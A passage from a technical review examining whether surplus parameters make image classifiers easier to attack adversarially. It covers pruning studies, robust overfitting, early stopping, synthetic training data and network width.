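A weight that can be removed is not necessarily left over from initialisation. Schoots and colleagues compared the smallest 40% of weights before training with the smallest 40% afterwards. The two sets would be identical if training had changed nothing, and would overlap by 16% if they were unrelated. In the first layer of the widest fully connected network, the overlap was 3.1%. Most of the weights that ended up small there had not started small, which is hard to reconcile with a layer full of untouched weights. In convolutional networks trained with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, the overlap in the convolutional layers was about 59%, so starting values had much more influence on which weights ended up small.

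The pruning method can also miss unneeded weights like those in the worked example, because it removes small weights first and counts whatever remains as needed. A weight attached to a pixel that is always blank could be large because it started large. Removing it would not reduce accuracy, but the method would keep it until near the end, so the true number of unneeded weights may be higher than the table shows.

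## What happens when surplus weights are removed

If surplus weights make a network easier to attack, deleting them should make it harder to attack. Researchers have pruned many networks and then attacked them, with conflicting results. The attacks differ greatly in strength, and pruning usually changes more than the number of weights.

### Counting paths

Goibert and colleagues expect pruning to help because of a formula for the gradient. A path starts at one pixel, follows one connection per layer and ends at one class score. It is active for a given image if every ReLU neuron along it is switched on. Write W(α) for the product of the weights along a path α. Then

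∂Fₖ/∂xⱼ = Σ W(α), summed over all active paths α from pixel j to class k

(Their definition of an active path also requires the pixel itself to be non-zero. That would exclude the paths that leftover weights open up from always-blank pixels, and the formula is correct without it.)

They use the overall size of these gradients as a proxy for vulnerability and see two ways to reduce it. One is to remove paths with large products, which would probably reduce accuracy. The other is to have fewer active paths. Pruning achieves this quickly, since removing half the weights in each of four layers leaves about a sixteenth of the paths.

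But the products can be positive or negative, so paths can partly cancel. If a pixel reaches a class score by two paths, with products of 0.6 and −0.5, the gradient is 0.1. Removing the second path raises it to 0.6, making the score six times as sensitive to that pixel. If the signs were random, the gradient would typically shrink with the square root of the number of paths, so keeping a sixteenth of the paths would leave about a quarter of the gradient. Training doesn't leave the signs random, though, and where it has made paths cancel, pruning can undo the cancellation.

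Removing paths can also shrink the score, because in a ReLU network without bias terms, each class score equals the sum of every pixel's value times its gradient, so the same paths contribute to both. An attacker cares about the ratio of the margin to the gradient, and removing paths may reduce both. Deleting the leftover weights in the worked example can only help, because their paths start at pixels with value zero and so add to the gradient without adding to the score. For other surplus weights, the formula doesn't determine whether deletion helps.

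Goibert and colleagues tried pruning on a LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST without adversarial training. They trained the network, removed under-optimised connections, reset the others to their starting values, trained it again and attacked the results with PGD. Removing about 67% looked best, but they say only that some pruning "might be helpful".

The evidence for this benefit is a single curve for one small network and one attack. Goibert and colleagues describe no comparison in which they removed the same number of other connections, so the benefit may not come from removing under-optimised edges in particular. Retraining also changes the remaining weights, so the missing edges are not the only difference between the pruned network and the original. The researchers expect on-manifold attacks to still work after pruning.

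### Pruning ordinary networks

The best-known evidence that pruning helps comes from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. They started with linear classifiers that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, repeatedly setting the smallest third of the remaining weights to zero and retraining. Pruning improved accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but did not increase the average ℓ₂ distance needed to fool the classifier. After the first round, that distance fell from 2.010 to 2.001 under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. This fits the leftover-weight account, in which many small idle weights matter far more under ℓ∞ than under ℓ₂.

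Guo and colleagues then pruned two small networks for MNIST and two deeper ones for CIFAR-10, none of them adversarially trained. Moderate pruning improved robustness against both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks, and heavy pruning reduced it. The ℓ∞ attacks were weak ones, the fast gradient sign method and a randomised version of it, while the ℓ₂ attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, take many steps.

They also tested two MNIST networks that earlier work had compressed to an extreme degree:

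| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method | Average ℓ₂ change needed by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 (fully connected) | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 (fully connected) | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

For the fully connected network, the effect of removing weights depends on the attack. Guo and colleagues warn that robustness can fall sharply before natural accuracy does. They saw this in another experiment, which used a penalty on the weights to make more neurons inactive. A moderate penalty raised the fully connected network's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 28.6% to 39.9%. A stronger one lowered it to 21.0%, although natural accuracy barely changed, from 98.2% to 98.0%. Parameters that aren't needed to classify ordinary digits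 may therefore still contribute to robustness.

Guo and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the gains. It gives an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, averaged over random prunings, that falls as more weights are removed. In their proof sketch, the reduction comes from the chance that pruning switches off every neuron in the last hidden layer, after which the output no longer depends on the input. That chance is close to zero in a network that still works, so the theorem explains little of the gains.

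Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed whole filters, the small tables of weights that a convolutional layer applies across an image. They trained, pruned and retrained the networks using only unmodified images. Pruning filters raised ResNet56's accuracy from 21.6% to 25.3% on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method at ε = 8/255. MobileNetV2, a compact network, gained 0.6 percentage points, and VGG16, an older design, lost 2.2.

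The improvement in ResNet56 doesn't seem to depend on deleting idle weights from the trained network. Jordao and Pedrini also trained the pruned architecture from new random weights for as long as the original. This network gained 3.64 points, against 3.68 for the version they had pruned and fine-tuned, even though it presumably had idle weights of its own.

The attack is also too weak to show that the gain is real. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *HYDRA* that an ordinarily trained VGG16 had a robust accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10 under many-step PGD at the same budget. For such a network, a gain of a few points under a single-step attack may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the network. Jordao and Pedrini nevertheless propose pruning as a defence that needs little computation. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2026) showed on language models in *Fewer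 Weights, More Problems* that attackers can exploit pruning itself.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports a result similar to theirs, using PGD as well as the single-step attack. It compares a dense network with one that had 80% of its weights removed, on two image collections, PACS and OfficeHome, that mix visual styles such as photographs and drawings. The sparse network was more robust at nearly every attack strength, which the paper attributes to "fewer exploitable directions". However, the dense network had standard training, while the sparse one came from a method designed to improve accuracy on unfamiliar styles, so the difference in robustness could come from that method rather than from the missing weights.

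### Sparser and wider at the same size

Pruning makes a network both sparser and smaller. Timpl, Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, separated the two by making networks wider while removing enough connections, chosen at random before training, to keep the number of weights fixed. The narrowest fully connected network had 128 hidden neurons and no missing connections, and the widest had 32,768 hidden neurons. They did the same with VGG and ResNet networks, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

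The researchers describe no adversarial training. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and three multi-step attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack's self-tuning version of it. Accuracy under every attack rose as networks became wider and sparser, then fell at extreme sparsity, along with natural accuracy, because so few connections remained between layers. They conclude that compressed networks lose robustness because they lose capacity, not because they are sparse.

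The design also separates the number of weights from the number of paths, which Goibert and colleagues' argument treats as rising and falling together. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and ten classes has about 100,000 weights and about a million paths. Making it four times as wide and keeping a quarter of the connections leaves the number of weights about the same but cuts the number of paths to about 250,000. If robustness then rises, the number of weights can't be the reason, but the number of paths could be.

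Timpl and colleagues' results therefore mildly support the path argument. But natural accuracy also tended to rise at first, and a network that classifies more unperturbed images correctly can score higher under attack without being more robust. Timpl and colleagues plot the attack results without stating the perturbation budget, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement is robustness.

### Pruning adversarially trained networks

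Networks adversarially trained to resist attacks have fewer surplus weights than ordinary networks. Guo and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary networks can lose more than 90% of their connections without losing accuracy. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization* (2023), Li, Qiu and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks generally need more non-zero weights, citing *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) by Ye, Xu and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' own comparison of ResNet-18 networks, adversarial training left fewer weights close to zero.

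Ye and colleagues' pruning method preserves robustness up to a point. Sehwag and colleagues compared it with their own on an adversarially trained VGG16 for CIFAR-10. When Ye and colleagues' method removed 90% of the weights, robust accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 44.2% before pruning, while natural accuracy fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. When it removed 99%, robust accuracy fell to 34.1% and natural accuracy to 55.2%.

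Sehwag and colleagues designed HYDRA in response to such losses. Pruning methods usually remove the smallest weights, on the assumption that these matter least. HYDRA instead gives every weight an importance score and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to keep the network's loss under attack low. It then removes the weights with the lowest scores and retrains the rest adversarially. The next table gives robust accuracy for a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 with a stronger form of adversarial training. The attack was PGD at 8/255, with 50 steps and ten restarts.

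| Weights removed | Sparse network trained from scratch | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original network) | 51.9% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

No pruned network here is more robust than the original. If surplus weights were a large source of vulnerability in this network, removing them should have produced a gain somewhere in the table, at least with the method that chooses weights by their effect on robustness. (Natural accuracy fell as well, from 82.7% to 80.5% in the 90% row for HYDRA, so not all of the removed weights were surplus.)

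This is good evidence against the general claim but weaker evidence against the leftover-weight mechanism, because adversarial training probably removes leftover weights by itself. An attack during training makes inputs that are otherwise always zero non-zero, in whatever direction raises the loss, so the leftover weights receive a gradient and shrink. Few may remain by the time the network is pruned.

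The effect of pruning on robust accuracy depends on the network's size and the task. When Sehwag and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from two residual networks, the wider WRN-28-10 lost 0.3 points of robust accuracy and the narrower WRN-28-4 lost 1.4. On ImageNet, removing 95% of a ResNet50's weights reduced its robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 32.0% to 21.4%, even with HYDRA. Removing whole filters did much more damage than removing single weights. Removing half of a VGG16's filters by size reduced its robust accuracy from 51% to 34.7%, or to 38.0% with HYDRA.

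The column for networks trained from scratch also counts against the claim. A network that is sparse from the start ends up much less robust than one that starts dense and is pruned later. With 1% of the weights, a network trained from scratch scores 17 points lower than one pruned with HYDRA. The extra parameters seem to help gradient descent find a robust solution, even if most of them can be removed afterwards.

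Li and colleagues make deliberate use of this. Their method, Twin-Rep, doubles the number of parameters during training by writing each weight as the product of two adjustable numbers. Weight decay pulls on both, so most products end up very close to zero and pruning does little damage. After training, each pair merges back into a single weight. On a VGG16 for CIFAR-10 with 99% of the weights removed, Twin-Rep reached 42.1% under AutoAttack, against 37.2% for HYDRA. A ResNet-18 trained this way went from 50.0% to 47.1% when it lost 99% of its weights, whereas one with ordinary weights went from 51.1% to 40.5%. (Li and colleagues do not name the attack behind the ResNet-18 figures.)

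### A robust network inside an ordinary one

One experiment in *HYDRA* appears to strongly support the claim that surplus weights make a network easier to attack. Sehwag and colleagues started with an ordinarily trained VGG16 that had a natural accuracy of 95.0% and a robust accuracy of 0%. They searched for half of its weights to remove and left the values of the other half unchanged. The remaining network had a robust accuracy of 43.5% under PGD at 8/255, not far below the 51.9% of an adversarially trained network.

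But Sehwag and colleagues chose which weights to delete through a form of adversarial training, using attacked images and gradient descent to make millions of yes-or-no choices. Such a search can create abilities that the original weights don't have. They took the idea from Ramanujan and colleagues, who found accurate networks inside randomly initialised ones, also without changing any weights. The accuracy of those networks came from the search, since a random network has no ability to recognise images that the deleted weights could have been hiding.

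The result supports the leftover-weight account only if the ordinary network did not use the deleted half of its weights. Sehwag and colleagues report robust accuracy for the 43.5% network but not its natural accuracy, so it is unclear whether the deleted weights were surplus. They also found that HYDRA removes some large weights from adversarially trained networks and keeps some small ones.

### Pruned networks under stronger attacks

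On SVHN, pruning 90% of a WRN-28-4's weights with HYDRA appeared to raise its accuracy under PGD from 60.1% to 62.8%. Li and colleagues later attacked a HYDRA network of the same type and sparsity, with the same natural accuracy of 94.4%. Its accuracy fell to 38.3% under a 100-step PGD attack and to 30.6% under AutoAttack. They give no AutoAttack figure for the dense network, so it is unclear whether pruning weakened the network, but the apparent gain of 2.7 points is unreliable.

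Weak testing is common in this area. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods that aim to prune a network while keeping it robust. Their developers had tested only nine of them with AutoAttack, though a few of the others predate it. They had tested three using PGD with fewer than ten steps. None had plotted a full curve of robustness against perturbation size, and only HYDRA's developers had tried several sizes.

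Piras and colleagues built a common benchmark to re-test pruning methods designed to preserve robustness. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) reports that this benchmark and an earlier one showed only marginal benefits over ordinary pruning by weight size. The methods aim to preserve as much as possible of the robustness produced by adversarial training, on the view that a network with fewer parameters is less able to represent the complicated boundary that robustness requires. Nearly all of this work concerns image classifiers. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) notes that far less exists on reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to choose actions.

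### Sensitivity in the weights that remain

Barsbey and colleagues identify one reason that networks that are easy to prune can be more vulnerable to attack. A layer's weights can stretch some directions of its input more than others. Suppose a layer stretches 100 perpendicular directions by a factor of 1 each, so that the overall size of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 10. A layer of the same overall size that acts equally on only four directions stretches each by a factor of 5. The second layer is much easier to compress, but an attacker who changes the input along one of those four directions gets five times the effect.

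The same happens when a few neurons hold most of a layer's weight. Barsbey and colleagues derive from this an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant that tends to grow as weight concentrates in fewer neurons or directions. To test the prediction, they trained networks with varying pressure to concentrate their weights and attacked them with the self-tuning version of PGD. In their fully connected networks, they fixed the overall size of each layer's weights so that only the concentration changed.

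Robust accuracy fell as concentration rose in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. This happened in ordinarily trained networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and in adversarially trained networks at 8/255, although the adversarially trained networks were more robust overall. Concentration also made the networks easier to fool with a single perturbation that works on many different images. Making all the weights larger reduced robustness but didn't make the networks more vulnerable to this kind of perturbation.

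Most of these comparisons are between unpruned networks of equal size. A network with more concentrated weights has more neurons it could lose without harm, so in that sense the networks with more surplus parameters were easier to attack. But the attacker used the few dominant neurons and directions, which pruning keeps. Goibert and colleagues give the opposite explanation, in which the attacker uses the idle ones.

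It also predicts that deleting the idle neurons won't help. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by removing filters from adversarially trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. A network trained to be compressible kept its accuracy much better under heavy pruning than an ordinary one, but it did not beat the unpruned ordinary network's natural or robust accuracy at any level of pruning. Retraining after pruning did not fix this, and robust accuracy fell much faster than natural accuracy. It helped to limit, during training, how unequal the largest 5% of filters in each layer could become, and to let the share of filters removed vary between layers.

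## Longer training and larger networks in adversarial training

Deep learning practitioners commonly use over-parametrised networks and train them for as long as possible, although statistics textbooks warn against both. Neither practice usually does much harm on ordinary inputs. Rice and colleagues, whom Goibert and colleagues cite for the danger of surplus parameters, asked whether this also holds for adversarial training. They found that training for too long makes networks much less robust, while making them larger mostly helps.

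### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues' main example repeats an experiment by Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The network is a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 (ten times as many filters per layer as the basic design). It trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), and the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error reached a low of 43.2% just after the first drop, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, although robust error on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

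Someone watching only natural accuracy would have missed it. Error on unmodified test images was 13.9% when the network was most robust and 13.4% at the end. (Wu and colleagues later traced the damage to lost perturbation stability.)

The same thing happened on four datasets and under both norms:

| Dataset | Norm | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% |
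| SVHN | ℓ₂ | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂ | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ₂ | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ₂ | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The ℓ₂ budget was 128/255, except for ImageNet, where the paper gives conflicting values.

The ImageNet increases are the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues took networks that other researchers had trained and trained them further, and the results fluctuated widely. Natural error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5% in the ℓ∞ case, so those networks were getting worse in general.

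Robust overfitting also occurred with single-step attacks and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances natural accuracy against stability. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the curves smoother, but the networks still overfitted and their best robust error was higher.

### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point in training when it was most robust. Rice and colleagues chose that point using 1,000 held-out training images, because choosing it with the test set would have biased the result. With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% at the best point in training.

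Early stopping also accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on ordinary PGD training. Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early and got 42.3% with the same architecture and attack.

They then tried the usual cures for overfitting on the ResNet18, each at its best setting:

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
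|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ₁ penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ₂ penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images labelled by a classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(An appendix gives 51.4% as the final error for the ℓ₂ penalty, which is still worse than early stopping.)

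The ℓ₁ penalty is the most relevant to surplus parameters because it tends to push unneeded weights to zero. If non-zero surplus weights caused robust overfitting, the penalty should have worked well against it. But robust error still rose by 4.4 points, and stronger penalties prevented the rise only by making the network worse throughout training. This evidence is indirect because Rice and colleagues do not count the weights that the penalty removed.

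The last remedy added 500,000 images from another collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and mixed them in equal parts with CIFAR-10 images in each training batch. Robust error then fluctuated over a range of almost 10 points instead of climbing steadily, so the final average was no better than early stopping alone. Combining the extra images with early stopping gave a robust error of 40.2%, the only clear improvement on early stopping.

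### Wider networks

Rice and colleagues also trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths, all of which overfitted. Raising the width factor from 10 to 20, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, still lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

As width increased, the final robust error fell, rose, and then fell again (a double descent curve), and it was still falling at the largest width the hardware could handle. Extra width therefore made the final network less robust within a range of narrower networks. This is the only part of the width experiment that supports the claim about parameters, and the support is weak. The rise came at widths well below those needed to fit every attacked training image, so those networks were not yet over-parametrised in the strict sense for adversarial training. The lowest robust error reached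 during training also continued to fall as networks grew, so early stopping retains the benefit of width.

In an appendix, Rice and colleagues compare a Wide ResNet with a ResNet18. The Wide ResNet was more robust, although it overfitted on the short training schedule used for TRADES and the ResNet18 did not. They suggest that the short schedule acted as early stopping and that the smaller network was less able to overfit. On a longer schedule, the ResNet18 also overfitted.

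The study therefore shows that training for too long harms robustness, not that having more parameters does. It is easy to misread because its abstract introduces over-parametrised networks and long training together before reporting that overfitting is harmful. The study also compares adversarially trained networks only with one another. Even after overfitting, its main network classified nearly half of the attacked images correctly, whereas Sehwag and colleagues' ordinarily trained network classified none.

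### Long training as added complexity

Longer training and greater width both raise effective model complexity. Longer training led to robust overfitting, but extra width beyond the bump made the networks more robust, so robust overfitting is not enough to show that more complexity harms robustness. Rice and colleagues conclude that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena.

A defender of the restated claim could reply that error may also go through a double descent over time, and that training stopped at the top of the bump. Later results make this unlikely, at least for training of practical length. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a similar Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy peaked at 54.6% and ended at 44.9% after 400 epochs. A run of 800 epochs ended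 at 44.6%, so there was no sign of recovery. (These figures also show that robust overfitting is not an artefact of testing with PGD.)

A weaker version of the claim holds, since a network can't memorise attacked training images unless it has enough capacity to fit them. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at four widths. Robust accuracy on the training images was 64% at a width factor of 1, 80% at 2, 97% at 5 and 99.6% at 10. The narrowest network had much less scope for robust overfitting, but only because it also did badly on the training images. As the networks grew, the gap between training and test robustness stayed large at first and then gradually shrank.

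### Memorising attacks and resisting them

Li and Li offer a theory of why a network might memorise attacks instead of learning to resist them. They consider a network that classifies ordinary images well but is easy to attack, and change it to give the correct answer everywhere an attacker can reach from each training image within the budget. The changed network is perfectly robust on its training set and still accurate on new images, but new images are as easy to attack as before because the changes don't cover the regions around them.

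With N training images of D coordinates each, the patches need roughly N × D extra parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and Li also prove that robustness on new inputs can require far more parameters. For some data, the number needed is exponential in D, even though the classes are well separated and a modest network can classify unmodified inputs.

On this account, a moderate number of extra parameters lets a network memorise, and a much larger number may let it become robust. That would fit Rice and colleagues' curve, in which extra width hurts over one range and then helps. But the exponential requirement is a worst case, and nobody has shown that it applies to photographs. The patches also don't realistically describe what networks do, since a ResNet18 overfits CIFAR-10 with about 11 million parameters, far fewer than the N × D of about 154 million.

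A small experiment by Li and Li bears more directly on surplus parameters, because adversarial training needed parameters that ordinary training didn't. They took a tiny convolutional network that could learn to classify MNIST digits accurately with ordinary training. After adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network gave every image the same label. Adversarial training still failed with eight times as many filters and hidden neurons, but with twelve times as many, robust accuracy on the training images rose from 11.7% to 99.3%.

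Li and Li also analyse how memorisation develops over training. In their model, one patch of each image contains a signal indicating the class, and the others contain random noise. The training attack can shrink the signal almost to nothing. The network first learns the signal well enough to classify unmodified images. But the signal is of little use on attacked images, so further training mostly teaches the network the noise in each training image. Memorising this noise helps the network classify the training images even under attack, but it doesn't help with new images, which have different noise.

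In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data. On new data, its natural accuracy was 98.5% and its robust accuracy was 17.5%. However, the attack could erase the signal entirely, so no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy on new data. The result therefore shows that memorisation can produce perfect robust accuracy in training even when high robust accuracy on new data is impossible, but it doesn't show that the network missed a robust solution.

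Realistic training shows some sign of the same process. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines test examples on which a network resisted attacks at its most robust point in training but not at the end. By then, the network still classified the unmodified examples correctly but had become highly sensitive to perturbations around them, probably because it had memorised noise in the training data. Its continued accuracy on the unmodified examples matches the nearly constant natural error in Rice and colleagues' main experiment.

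### Fitting the training data without losing robustness

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, under certain conditions, infinitely many networks fit every attacked training image and still have low robust error on new inputs. The classes must be separated by at least twice the attack budget, and the budget must be less than a sixth of the distance between the two closest training inputs. The correct class must also be reasonably clear for every input, and its probability must vary smoothly across inputs.

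The number of parameters such a network needs is of the order of

n + ζ^(−d/α) · log(1/ζ)

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of input coordinates, α the smoothness of the class probabilities (roughly, how many times one can differentiate them), and ζ the least amount by which they differ from one half. If α is large compared with d, the second term is small, and a number of parameters proportional to n is enough. Otherwise it grows exponentially with d, much like Li and Li's worst case.

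The proof also shows why fitting noisy labels does so much damage under attack. To fit a mislabelled training image under attack, the network must give the wrong answer everywhere within the budget δ of that image. An unmodified test image is affected only if it falls within δ of the mislabelled one, but an attacker can push a test image into the wrong region from anywhere within 2δ. In d dimensions, the larger region has 2^d times the volume. Shi and colleagues' lower bound on this damage is zero if the labels contain no noise.

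Two findings about the perturbation budget are consistent with this account. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe at larger budgets and less pronounced at 2/255. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) also finds that robust overfitting dominates when the training attack is strong, but suggests that it is caused by training examples on which the network's loss is already small.

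Shi and colleagues prove that these robust networks exist but do not show how training could find them. They also assume that the data are not too concentrated in any part of the input space, which is doubtful for photographs. Others have proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit harmlessly. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines this question for two-layer transformers, using real images and synthetic training sets of at most 22 examples.

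Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, explain how adversarial training can itself make a function more sensitive. Kernel regression fits data with a weighted combination of fixed functions and approximates the training of extremely wide networks. Zhang and Li add a penalty λ that discourages complicated fits and consider small attacks of size ε.

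If λ is much smaller than ε², the adversarial fit becomes almost flat at each training point, because a flat function changes least when an attacker moves the input. It still has to reach the next training value, so it must be steeper in between. A straight line from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 has a slope of 1 throughout, while a cubic curve that joins the same points and is flat at both ends reaches a slope of 1.5 in the middle. In the cases Zhang and Li analyse, too small a penalty gives the adversarial fit a larger Lipschitz constant than an ordinary fit. In two of these cases, they also prove that the adversarial fit has a larger error, and that a suitable penalty makes both the error and the Lipschitz constant smaller than in an ordinary fit.

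Early stopping can play the same role as the penalty. Zhang and Li's test on MNIST digits only partly agrees. It used random noise instead of attacks, and training with noise beat ordinary training even with the smallest penalty. When the task was to tell 2s from 7s, training with noise gave an error of 0.16 and an estimated Lipschitz constant of 3.3, compared with 0.21 and 5.8 for ordinary training. Zhang and Li suspect numerical problems.

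Their account does not attribute the problem to width, because the kernel model represents an extremely wide network throughout and only the penalty or the stopping time changes. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* finds a similar contrast in ordinary training. With early stopping, an extremely wide network's error under attack falls with more data at the best rate any method can guarantee, but if training continues until the same network fits noisy data exactly, that error grows without limit. Fu and Wang reach a similar conclusion about prolonged adversarial training of wide networks in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023).

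None of these explanations is generally accepted. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists others based on training stability, training dynamics and the limits of what networks can represent.

### Large synthetic datasets

Wang and colleagues showed that enough extra data can eliminate robust overfitting. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce new images in the style of CIFAR-10. The generator had itself trained only on CIFAR-10. They then trained 28-layer Wide ResNets adversarially for 400 epochs on mixtures of real and generated images, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255:

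| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | Robust accuracy at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

An epoch always contained 50,000 images, however many were available, so every network in the table trained for the same number of steps. The networks also had the same architecture and differed only in how often they saw the same images. So the harm comes from repeating too few examples, and neither long training nor a large network is enough to cause it. With 20 million generated images, longer training even raised final robust accuracy, from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a network that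 saw only synthetic images, each only once, was more robust than the previous best.

Once overfitting was gone, network size became the limit. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains beyond 500,000 images to insufficient capacity. With 1 million generated images and the same training schedule, a larger Wide ResNet with 70 layers reached 65.5%, against 63.4% for the 28-layer one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise reports that the gains from more data fade unless the network also grows, in this case for networks with a Lipschitz constant limited to 1.

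A small network can be more robust than a large one if it is trained on more data. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), a ResNet-18 trained with synthetic images was more robust than a Wide ResNet that had 16 times as many parameters but was trained without those images. Anyone comparing the robustness of small and large networks therefore has to keep the training data the same.

For CIFAR-10, robust overfitting is no longer a practical problem when at least half a million good images can be generated. It remains a problem when data are scarce and no good generator is available. Image quality also matters. With a million crude images, made in five sampling steps instead of 20, Wang and colleagues' network reached only 57.8% robust accuracy. Even with generated data, they keep early stopping as a default because it adds little overhead and does no harm.

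## Width and sensitivity to small input changes

Goibert and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues on the danger of surplus parameters. Wu and colleagues asked whether width helps in adversarial training after comparing two 34-layer Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, one with ten times as many filters per layer as the other. The wider network had a lower loss on unmodified images, as expected, but attacks changed its predictions more. This larger change was already visible during training, so it was not a form of overfitting.

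### Correct and stable predictions

Robust accuracy requires predictions that are both correct and stable, and extra width can improve correctness while reducing stability. Wu and colleagues argue that natural accuracy trades off against perturbation stability, not against robust accuracy as researchers usually describe it, and that robust accuracy is the result of the two.

Most of their experiments use TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. The network turns its scores into a probability for each class, p(x), and TRADES minimises

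ℓ(θ, x, y) + λ · [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The correct class y appears only in the ordinary loss, so the KL term favours the same output everywhere near x, whether or not that output is correct. A very large λ therefore pushes the network towards a constant output, which is perfectly stable.

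Zhang and colleagues used λ = 6. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier researchers chose λ on small networks and reused the value for wide ones, because tuning it on wide networks takes so long.

### Results at three widths

Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer Wide ResNets with width factors of 1, 5 and 10, trying six values of λ from 6 to 21. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 and averaged three runs. The next table gives the results at λ = 6 and at the best λ for each width.

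| Width factor | λ | Natural accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At λ = 6, stability falls by about a point with each increase in width. Robust accuracy rises by almost seven points between factors 1 and 5 because the wider network classifies many more images correctly. Between factors 5 and 10 it drops slightly, by less than the variation between runs. Someone who kept λ at 6 would conclude that the last doubling of the width did not help. Huang, Wang and colleagues likewise report in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that more parameters do not necessarily help adversarially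 trained networks.

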